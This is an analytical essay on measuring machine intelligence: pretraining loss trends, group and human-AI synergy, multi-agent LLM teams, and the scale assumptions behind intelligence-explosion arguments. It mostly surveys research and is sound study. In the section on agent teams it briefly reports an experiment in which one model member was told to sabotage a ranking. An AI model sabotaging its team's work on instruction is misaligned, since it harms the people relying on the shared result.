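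OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not trained on. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

This is sound as a statement about prediction error. If we use perplexity instead of its logarithm, the later pace is still between six and seven times the earlier one. But the figure means little as a measure of ability unless equal falls in loss are equal gains in ability. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which has a true zero and equal steps but correlates only weakly with intelligence.

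Loss doesn't even rank finished models reliably, because it leaves out everything they learn after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, despite nearly three years of progress between them. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52% (95% CI*, compared open models with equal perplexity and found that newer ones still scored higher on the ECI, with scores rising about half as fast as those of the best open models. Rescaling loss can't reproduce this improvement, because any rescaling gives the same ability to models with the same loss.

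Loss is also hard to compare between companies because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 20 on a passage, but one divides it into 25 tokens and the other into 20. Their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, though they predict the passage equally well. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but differences in the test material would remain. Kaplan has now published Anthropic's loss curve too, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development.

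The break in OpenAI's trend doesn't appear in the ECI or in METR's own index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use several output tokens. Loss is measured one token at a time, while most benchmarks let a model write out its reasoning.

The faster fall in loss may also be temporary. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. In that case, the seven-fold figure would mostly reflect OpenAI catching up. A few more models should help show whether the change of pace is lasting, since the fall in loss would slow again once the accumulated improvements had been released.

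## Can a group be more intelligent than every member, and a machine more intelligent than the group?

Suppose three people each have an independent 40% chance of solving a problem. If the group can recognise a right answer when someone proposes one, it fails only when all three members fail, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of the time. The group succeeds the other 78.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as any member alone.

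Now suppose they answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote. The group is right if all three members are right (0.4³ = 0.064) or exactly two are (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288). The total is 0.352, so the group does worse than every member.

A machine with a 60% chance of solving each problem does better than every member and the voting group, but worse than the group that recognises right answers. A machine can therefore be more intelligent than every member, on any reading of that phrase, without being more intelligent than the members together.

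The figure of 0.784 also depends on how much the members' abilities overlap. The group solves only 40% of the problems if all three members can solve the same 40%, and all of them if the members overlap as little as possible. The group also has to recognize the right answer when a member finds it, which is easy for a password and hard for a medical diagnosis. If it does so less than about 77% of the time, the machine solves more problems than the group.

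A majority vote is more accurate than the individual members when each is right more than half the time. Three people who are each right 60% of the time reach 64.8% by majority vote, and 101 such people reach about 98%. But 101 people who are each right 40% of the time reach about 2%.

### Weak and strong synergy

Psychologists say a group shows weak synergy if it does better than its average member, and strong synergy if it does better than its best member. If three people would score 30, 50 and 80 alone and score 70 together, they show weak but not strong synergy.

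"Best member" can mean the person with the highest overall score or whoever does best on each problem. In the opening example, every member has an overall score of 0.4, but someone who always copied the answer of a member who had solved the problem would score 0.784. A group can beat that second standard only by finding answers that none of its members would have found alone, because choosing among their separate answers can at most match it.

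Alexander's election among environments rules out strong synergy, but ordinary test scores don't, so researchers can check for it by experiment.

### Groups against their best members

For *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues asked people to break a code in which ten letters stood for ten numbers. On each trial, the players proposed a sum in letters, saw the answer in letters, guessed at the code and learned whether the guess was right. For example, if A was 3, B was 5 and H was 8, asking for A + B would give H.

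Groups of three, four and five people needed fewer trials to solve a code than the best of an equal number of people working alone. This comparison is demanding because the best of three separate attempts already benefits from having three chances. Besides pooling their answers, the groups proposed more complex sums, which can reveal more of the code per trial. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three, and pairs did worse.

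Code-breaking suits groups because a member who is right can prove it to the others. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes several older experiments, most of which also favoured groups. In one from 1932, four-person groups solved logic problems much more often than individuals did. On the problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions the groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer rejected them. In a 1938 experiment, groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. These older experiments are weaker evidence than Laughlin's, since a group can beat a typical individual without beating its best member.

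### A general factor for groups

Groups may have a general ability, like the one Spearman proposed for people, that makes some of them good at many different tasks. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues tested this in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), with 699 people in 192 groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and planning a shopping trip. The average correlation between tasks was 0.28, and the largest factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. In a second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, it accounted for 44%.

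The researchers called this factor c. In the first study, a group's c score correlated at 0.52 with how well it later played checkers against a computer. The intelligence of its members predicted this much less well. Across both studies, c correlated at only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower in groups where a few people dominated the conversation.

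The 43% reflects a fairly modest tendency for the same groups to do well across tasks. The first study had only five tasks, so the largest factor would capture at least 20% of the variance even if the tasks were unrelated. By the researchers' own threshold for ruling out chance, random data could give about 28%. An average correlation of just 0.28 among five equally related tasks would give 42%.

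Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that the collective intelligence factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. They suspected that even the modest correlations were partly artificial. A group that isn't trying will do badly at everything, which makes unrelated tasks correlate. Groups tested under shared conditions may also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to ability. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied.

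*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. How the members worked together predicted it best, followed by their individual skill and the group's composition. Woolley and Malone co-wrote the paper. By late 2019, every attempt by independent researchers to reproduce the factor had failed at least partly, while all those involving Woolley or her co-authors had succeeded. Pooling more data from the same laboratories can't resolve that difference.

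Researchers also disagree about how much the members' intelligence matters. *High-performing teams* cites experiments by Bates and Gupta in which the members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, whereas Woolley's correlation of 0.15 implies about 2%. The number of factors in collective intelligence isn't settled either. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) found that a model with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning fitted the data better than the alternatives they tried.

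Even if the c factor were undisputed, it would only measure how a group compares with other groups, as IQ measures how a person compares with other people. The group with the highest c could still do worse than its best member on every task.

### People working with AI

The smallest mixed group is one person and one machine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations.

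| Person and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two, person or AI, would have done better alone than they did together. The second row of the 2026 analysis is less certain than the first because only 171 of its 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone.

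Part of the loss may be due to luck, which inflates the better partner's score just as it inflates the top score in a sample. If two partners are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations, the higher score would overstate their ability by about 0.06 standard deviations on average. That's too small to explain the losses in the table, but it could turn a tie into an apparent loss.

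The averages also combine opposite results. In the 2024 analysis, human-AI combinations beat the better partner by 0.46 when the person was better alone, but trailed it by 0.54 when the AI was better alone.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The bird result is strong synergy. The hotel result is weak synergy, since 69% is above the average for the person and the AI working alone (64%) but below the AI's 73%. If their mistakes on the reviews were independent, at least one of them was right about 88% of the time, so people often chose the wrong answer when the right one was available. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final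 decision.

The kind of task may matter too. In the 2024 analysis, choosing between fixed options led to losses, while creating something, such as text or an image, led to an average gain of 0.19 that could have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. This fits the idea that deciding whom to believe is the difficult part, though the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways.

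Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, report a more encouraging result from 667 people's answers to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone got 55.5% right, while GPT-4o got 71% and Llama-3.1-8B got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by 16. This suggests that a person with Llama did about as well as GPT-4o alone, and that a person with GPT-4o did better still.

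People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone, so copying the AI can't explain all of their improvement. The researchers contrast this with an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people saw the AI's advice and explanation but couldn't talk to it. Those people did better than people working alone only on questions the AI got right, and they did worse on every question it got wrong. Conversation may therefore be what allows a pair to find answers that neither would find alone, although the two experiments used different questions and different AI systems.

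The people who worked best alone weren't always the best at working with AI. The correlation between the two abilities was at most about 0.64, so even a perfect ranking of people by their individual scores can change when they all get the same assistant.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the possible gain from synergy shrinks as the machine improves. If a model alone gets 98% of the questions right, a partner can add at most two percentage points, and a partner who wrongly overrules it on more than 2% of questions will lower the score.

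### Teams of artificial agents

Researchers were testing groups of artificial agents before language models became capable. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) proposes a framework for such tests and simulates some of them. In *Factors of Collective Intelligence*, Chmait, Dowe and colleagues (2016) compare collectives with their isolated members. Dowe had helped design the anytime test described earlier, and their work also draws on universal intelligence. A report by Chmait, Dowe and colleagues (2022) scores groups of agents on simplified tasks of differing algorithmic complexity, which determines an environment's weight in Legg and Hutter's measure. Some cooperative groups scored significantly higher per agent than others. In related tests, agents that could observe little of their surroundings sometimes did much better once they could exchange messages.

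Scoring per agent prevents a group from winning through numbers alone, but the result depends on how one divides the credit. The three people in the opening example solve 0.784 problems on average when they all work on the same one, or 0.26 per person. Working on three separate problems, they would average 0.4 each. The group is therefore more likely to solve a given problem than a member working alone, but it solves fewer problems in total than its members would separately.

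Researchers can test teams of language models on harder tasks. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four models discuss each problem for four rounds, then took a majority vote. The table gives the share of 100 problems solved on each benchmark. The "told" teams were told which model had the most expertise on each problem, and the last column gives the share that at least one model solved alone.

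| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told the expert | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

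The paper's main result, that teams fall short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, compares the ordinary teams with the last column, which is the score of someone who always knew which model to believe. Against the best single model, the shortfall is 0.5 to 2 percentage points on four benchmarks, too small to mean much with 100 problems. The only large shortfall is 10.5 points, in mathematics. So the ordinary teams showed no strong synergy, but they usually did about as well as their best model.

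Teams that were told which member was the expert beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. This shows that the models had useful expertise between them that the ordinary teams failed to use. It isn't a fair test of a team's own ability, though, because the researchers supplied information that the single model didn't have and that nobody would have in practice.

The same researchers gave weaker models a classic exercise in which a team that has crash-landed on the Moon ranks 15 items by importance for survival. One member received all the expert information. The team's errors were 79% larger than that member's, and 82% larger when the others knew who the expert was. Earlier research found that human teams reach the expert's level when they know who it is. The models tended to propose compromises between the expert's ranking and their own, and larger teams lost more of the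 expert's advantage. Because of this tendency to compromise, a member told to sabotage the ranking also did little damage.

Results in other comparisons vary widely by task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that teams did 57% to 80.8% better than a single agent on a test of financial analysis, but 2% to 15% worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) also describes the evidence as mixed. Agents in a team can check each other's work and divide up material too long for one agent, but coordination takes effort, and they can end up with conflicting versions of the work.

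### Machines against crowds and teams

Forecasting is a good test of a machine against a group because people's forecasts are easy to combine. Suppose a shop will sell 100 loaves tomorrow, and three people predict 80, 110 and 125. Their average, 105, is closer than any of the three predictions. A machine that predicts 108 is more accurate than every person but less accurate than the group's average.

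Averaging guarantees weak synergy in the following sense:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the predictions

Here the members' average squared error is 375 and the variance of their predictions is 350. The difference, 25, is the squared error of the average prediction, which is off by 5. Unless everyone makes the same prediction, the average prediction has a smaller squared error than the members have on average. Crowds do well when their members err in different directions, but the average prediction doesn't always beat the best member. If the predictions were 110, 120 and 130, the average would be off by 20 and the best member by only 10.

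The same rule applies to probabilities, which forecasters often score by squared error. In a 2024 paper, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues compared the combined forecasts of 12 language models with those of 925 people on 31 yes-or-no questions. They found no statistically significant difference, but with only 31 questions, the study could easily have missed a moderate one. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a score of 0.101 for the best language model on its ForecastBench test, against 0.081 for a group of people with outstanding forecasting records (lower is better). Extrapolating the trend, it projected that models would catch up in about November 2026.

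An AI system has already outscored the best human team in a team contest. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university students, each team had three people, one computer and five hours. The best team solved 11 of the 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12 under the same time limit. Google's Gemini solved ten, including one that no human team solved. Gemini and the best human team were incomparable under dominance, because each solved at least one problem the other did not. The contest's rules, which count problems solved, would have placed the human team ahead of Gemini.

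The result is good evidence that machines could beat particular teams of three at this kind of problem. A larger group might have done better, but not just by pooling the teams' answers, because no team had solved the twelfth problem. Large groups can also be hard to organise well. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, won a game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves. The crowd probably still showed a good deal of weak synergy, because most of its members could not have played nearly as well alone.

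### Are companies or humanity superintelligent?

The team of Einsteins in Koch's review corresponds to what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence, a system made up of many smaller intellects. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of his book, such a system is especially good at tasks that its members can divide up and work on at the same time. Adding members or organising them better can improve it.

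For Bostrom, a collective superintelligence must perform far better than any current system across many very general areas. No existing company can qualify, and neither can humanity today, because both are current systems. The threshold depends on the period used for comparison, and Bostrom adds that modern humanity might approach superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, when the population was at most a thousandth of today's.

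Without that threshold, one can still ask whether a group outperforms every member. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, a company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, which no individual could do. But no number of people could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists probably could not have invented general relativity, according to the site.

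On a task that can't be divided, a group can do as well as its best member by giving that person the work, so the physicists might have succeeded if one of them had been Einstein. If humanity could always find the right person and trust their answer without delay, it would dominate every individual, tying on some tasks and winning on the rest. Real groups fall short of this. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a shoplifter in a large store. The company responds no faster than the one employee who sees the theft, and any smarter response has to come from procedures it set up months before.

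Adding members is also different from making one member faster. According to the same post, a person who thought and acted ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner. Communication makes the difference larger, because the number of pairs who may need to talk rises from three in a group of three to 45 in a group of ten and almost half a million in a group of a thousand. But ten people bring different knowledge to the group, which speeding up one person does not do.

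A reader commenting on the AI Impacts article proposes a higher standard, arguing that companies aren't superintelligent because outsiders can often see how they could do better. For example, a company's share price may jump when it dismisses a chief executive because many investors had recognised for years that the executive should go. AI Impacts replies that this standard is relative, so a company might meet it compared with one group but not another. The standard is stricter than strong synergy, because a team can beat each of its members and still make mistakes that one of them could have pointed out.

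A machine can beat every member of an organisation and still lose to the organisation as a whole. A machine could also outperform a company of average programmers but lose to one brilliant programmer outside it.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

The result of a contest between people and machines can depend on how many of each take part. The next table again uses people with a 40% chance of success and a machine with a 60% chance. We assume that all attempts are independent and that both sides recognise a right answer.

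| Comparison | People | Machine | Who is ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person and one run | 40% | 60% | Machine |
| Three people and one run | 78.4% | 60% | People |
| Three people and three runs | 78.4% | 93.6% | Machine |
| 17 people and one run | 99.98% | 60% | People |

The last row is the fair comparison if a run costs 17 times as much as a person, which is roughly the cost ratio between GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 and the people who completed its games. If a run costs much less than a person, equal spending favours the machine even more than equal numbers do. Someone deciding whom to hire should probably compare the two sides at equal spending. A test of what either side can do at its best could give both an unlimited budget.

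Equal time can mean equal total working time or equal elapsed time. Three people who work in parallel for an hour use three hours of labour, and so does one person who makes three one-hour attempts in a row. The person working alone remembers the earlier attempts but finishes two hours later. In an emergency, the group's speed would matter more.

For language models, the closest equivalent of working time is the amount of text they produce while reasoning. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single models with five kinds of team, including one whose members debate, on questions that require combining several facts. Each team had the same total allowance of reasoning text as a single model. The table gives average results for four models on two sets of questions.

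| Reasoning allowance | Single model | Debating team |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 tokens | 39.0% | 38.0% |

At every computing allowance except the smallest, single models were the best system or statistically tied with it. The researchers attribute many of the reported advantages of teams to extra computing. Teams and single models didn't always use the same amount of computing when given the same allowance. Single Gemini models stopped well short of their limit, while teams of the same model produced more visible reasoning because they answered several separate requests.

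The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect single models to do at least as well as teams. If one agent has all the relevant information and sends a summary to another, the summary can't contain more information about the answer than the original. The first agent could in principle do anything the second does with the summary, by writing it and continuing from there. A team can still do better if a single model loses track of a long document and the team's summaries keep the important parts. The argument also doesn't cover teams whose members start with different information, which is a common reason for people to form a team.

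Any comparison with a group must therefore specify how its members can communicate, because the same people can perform differently when they can talk for an hour than when they can only vote. The rules should also specify whether each side can check its answers. In the ICPC comparison, OpenAI's system and the student teams could both submit solutions and learn whether they were correct.

### Are many copies one system?

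Ten copies of a model with the same instructions all have the same expected score. The best member is therefore expected to score the same as the average member, so any group of copies that shows weak synergy also shows strong synergy.

How much extra copies help depends on whether they fail on different problems. If each copy of a model has an independent 60% chance of solving any problem, there is an 84% chance that at least one of two copies succeeds. If the model always solves the same 60% of problems and always fails the rest, a thousand copies still solve 60%. Real models are somewhere in between. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's tasks that take people around two hours, and more independent attempts at those tasks might not have helped.

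*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* lists four properties of a team: its members work from their own information, work at the same time, exchange messages and can each make mistakes. By this description, ten copies that work separately and never communicate aren't a team. A comment on AISafety.info's article similarly distinguishes running many copies in parallel from organising them into a collective. It suggests that clever enough organisation might let many human-level intelligences act as one greater intelligence.

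These properties don't determine where one system ends and another begins. A company could sell a chatbot that secretly runs 16 copies of a model and returns the answer they vote for. Its users would call it one model, although three people who voted on an answer would be called a group. OpenAI's ICPC entry combined GPT-5 and an experimental model, so it could be counted as either a group or a single contestant.

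Either description works for a ranking if the comparison uses it consistently. If the 16 copies count as one machine because they share an owner and a goal, then a company's employees, who also work for one owner towards a common goal, are a reasonable opponent. If the comparison is with a single person, one should also report what a single copy can do. Otherwise, a developer could make a machine "more intelligent than every human" just by running more copies of a model that most people can beat.

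## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion need a numerical measure?

I. J. Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could, and that the new machine could design a better one still. This part of the argument needs only a ranking. But he concluded that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence "far behind", and a ranking doesn't measure how far apart two systems are.

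### From "better" to "far better"

Suppose people can design a machine more intelligent than themselves, and a more intelligent designer can always design a more intelligent machine. Let M₁ be the most intelligent machine that people can design. M₁ is more intelligent than people, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any they can design, including M₁. Let M₂ be the most intelligent machine that M₁ can design. The same reasoning gives M₃, M₄ and so on without end. Each step depends only on which of two designers or machines is more intelligent, so rescaling intelligence scores without changing their order doesn't affect the argument.

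But an AI could improve itself infinitely many times and still gain only a limited amount. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes this objection from the computer scientist Toby Walsh. For example, suppose people are at level 1, and a designer at level x can design machines up to level 1 + x/2. The machines reach levels 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Each is more intelligent than the last, but none reaches level 2, so none would be superintelligent if superintelligence started at level 10.

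A ranking would be enough for the argument if there were only finitely many levels between people and the target. With nine levels in between, the tenth machine, if not an earlier one, would reach the target, because each machine must rank at least one level above the one before.

Chalmers uses δ for the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ (a machine more intelligent than any human) and its creator, and requires every later machine to exceed its creator by at least δ. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains would approach a limit. Chalmers correctly replied that his definition excludes such a series, but the definition doesn't guarantee that anyone will be able to build the next machine. For that, Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design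 intelligent systems.

The size of a step also depends on the scale. Suppose a mouse scores 1, the most intelligent human scores 10, and successive machines score 11, 12, 13 and so on. To be AI++, a machine must be at least as far above that human as the human is above the mouse.

| Scale | Mouse | Human | Score needed for AI++ | First machine to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 10 | 19 | 9th |
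| log₁₀ x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 90th |
| −1/x | −1 | −0.1 | 0.8 | None |

The machines are the same in every row. On the logarithmic scale, they still become superintelligent, but their steps shrink from 0.041 to 0.004 along the way, so Chalmers's minimum step no longer holds. On the last scale, every score is below zero, so no machine can reach 0.8.

Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. He therefore limits the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence. This probably excludes rescaling a measure x to −1/x, but intuition is a poor guide to whether x or its logarithm is the better scale.

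Defining superintelligence by a particular ability, such as being able to cure every known disease, would avoid the problem, because whether the sequence ever produces a machine with that ability doesn't depend on the spacing of the scores. But we would still need a reason to think the sequence doesn't stall before reaching such a machine.

A series of steps may never reach some higher level, even if every step is significant. Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, gives the example of computer programs whose running times grow as n, n², n³ and so on, where n is the size of the input. Each grows significantly faster than the one before, but 2ⁿ outgrows them all. Alexander thinks machine intelligence could plausibly have this structure too. The real-number scores of successive machines would then have to get closer and closer together below some limit, as they did for his master agent's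 series, and measurement errors would eventually be larger than the differences between them. He gives no evidence that real machines are like this, but the possibility shows that Chalmers's minimum step is a substantial assumption.

### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It uses an ability G that amplifies itself, such as programming, and an ability H that we care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning. He assigns every system a positive number for each ability and defines two ways in which one ability can rise with another.

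| Relation | Definition |
|---|---|
| G strictly tracks H | If G(a) > G(b), then H(a) ÷ H(b) is at least G(a) ÷ G(b) |
| G loosely tracks H | For every value y, there is a value x such that any system with G above x has H above y |

Let G′(a) be the highest value of G among the systems that a can create. G is self-amplifying if we can create a system with a higher G than our own, and if G strictly tracks G′ among that system and its successors, with us as the starting point.

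Suppose our own programming ability is 10 and the best system we can create has an ability of 12. That system's G is 1.2 times ours, so its G′ must be at least 1.2 times ours, or at least 14.4. A system at 14.4 can create one at 17.28, and so on. The 26th system in the series is more than 100 times as good at programming as we are. If G loosely tracks H, H will also eventually pass any level we choose.

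This version doesn't require all abilities to rise together. For example, Chalmers doubts that better designers will be happier, but thinks it somewhat more plausible that they will be better at creating happy systems. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devised would be too human-centred. Chalmers answered that such a measure would still capture something people care about, which is all the argument requires of H.

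### Does G need a ratio scale?

Strict tracking compares ratios, so it can hold on one scale and fail on another. If we take base-10 logarithms of the programming scores, 10, 12 and 14.4 become 1, 1.079 and 1.158. The first system now has 1.079 times our ability, but the best system it can create has only 1.073 times the first system's ability, so strict tracking fails even though the systems haven't changed.

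Chalmers's basic definition requires only that higher numbers go with greater ability, though he adds that one might ask for more. Under the basic definition, G does not need a ratio scale, and his argument works if strict tracking holds on at least one scale that ranks the systems correctly. A defender can therefore choose whichever of these scales suits the argument.

This makes the premise too easy to satisfy. For example, the machines that never reached level 2 satisfy it if we replace each level x with 1 ÷ (2 − x). People and their successive machines then score 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each machine can create another with exactly twice its score, so G is self-amplifying and grows without limit, even though the machines are the same as before.

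H can prevent this trick. If H is the original level, no value of G is high enough to raise H to 2, so loose tracking fails. But if H is also just a ranking, someone could rescale it in the same way. H therefore needs a meaning of its own, such as the number of effective drugs a system can design in a year. With an H like that, the argument doesn't need a ratio scale for programming ability, let alone for intelligence.

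### When rescaling creates a singularity

Walsh similarly points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if we measure intelligence by its logarithm. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that the same progress can show increasing returns on one fairly natural scale and diminishing returns on another.

The paper calls two measures "similar" if growth without limit on either one implies growth without limit on the other. A score and its logarithm are similar in this sense. Taking logarithms can make an explosion look gradual, but it can't turn growth without limit into growth with a ceiling. It also can't remove a vertical asymptote, because if a score goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds that growth with a vertical asymptote is harder to achieve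 than recent economics-inspired models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without having one.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) gives an example of two measures that aren't similar. He imagines a world where chess is the only task. A perfect strategy exists, because a player could in theory work through every possible continuation, though doing so may take more computing power than anyone will ever have. Suppose a perfect player has skill 1, and the best program at time t has skill I = t.

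| Time | Skill I | 1 ÷ (1 − I) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1,000 |

Skill rises steadily to its ceiling, while the transformed score goes to infinity over the same period. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible because an increase of 0.001 seems like a tiny improvement anywhere on it. This is a judgment about the spacing between scores, so ranking the programs can't confirm it. The ranking does show that nothing plays better than a perfect player, which remains true however the scores are rescaled.

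Universal intelligence also has a ceiling, since no agent can score higher than AIXI. Hutter still leaves open the possibility of an explosion, because in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage in score might decide which agents survive or gain power.

A simple calculation supports him. If a system gets each step of a project right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is about 1 in 23,000. At 99.9%, the chance is 37%. The success rate per step has risen by less than one percentage point, but the system can now finish projects that were practically impossible before. A measure of intelligence with an upper limit, as this success rate has at 100%, can therefore be a poor guide to what more intelligent machines could do.

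### Speed

The argument for a "speed explosion" doesn't depend on any measure of intelligence, because speed already has a ratio scale. Suppose AI designers run on the computers they design, and double the speed of those computers every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, and the one after that takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The laws of physics would eventually stop the doublings.

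Hutter warns that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion. If a simulated world and everyone in it ran twice as fast, its inhabitants would notice no difference unless they could see outside. If only one inhabitant ran faster, that inhabitant would have more time to think before each decision and would probably decide better, though perhaps only up to a point. Hutter doesn't think there is a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

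Chalmers accepts that the boundary is hard to draw, and suggests separating improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms and then stipulating which ones count as intelligence. For practical purposes, speed might be enough. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did over five years in the Manhattan Project. Even if its ideas were no better than theirs, he would put it at least as far above us as we are above dogs.

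### Will the improvements continue?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent quantity. He objects instead to the assumption that it will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

The word "accelerating" is ambiguous because growth can be measured in relative or absolute terms. Going from 1 to 2 is the same relative growth as going from 2 to 4, but the same absolute growth as going from 2 to 3. Exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms, and it can be slow. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. In Bostrom's model, by contrast, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months.

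Thorstad gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Bottlenecks also limit growth, since speeding up nine-tenths of a process can make the whole at most ten times faster. Shortages of energy and materials can also end rapid growth. A model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but Thorstad cites projections that it will level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

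These examples count drugs, dollars and people, so unlike Thorstad's evidence about performance, they don't depend on how anyone measures intelligence. Thorstad argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, makes the same argument using more than 30 years of computer chess ratings. But Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a program that gains 50 points a year multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.33 every year, which is exponential growth. A linear rise in ratings therefore can't show that chess ability itself grew linearly.

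Thorstad's objection is stronger when he asks what large multiples of intelligence mean. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022. Anyone who thinks intelligence rises in proportion to hardware has to explain in what sense computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that a relatively small difference in design ability led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer. Turing's advantage as a designer, he also notes, may not have been small. Calling it small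 assumes a scale of design ability, which Chalmers doesn't provide.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. If one generation improves by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. If the gains shrink more slowly, as 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the generation), intelligence eventually passes every level, but a hundredfold increase takes about 60 billion billion generations.

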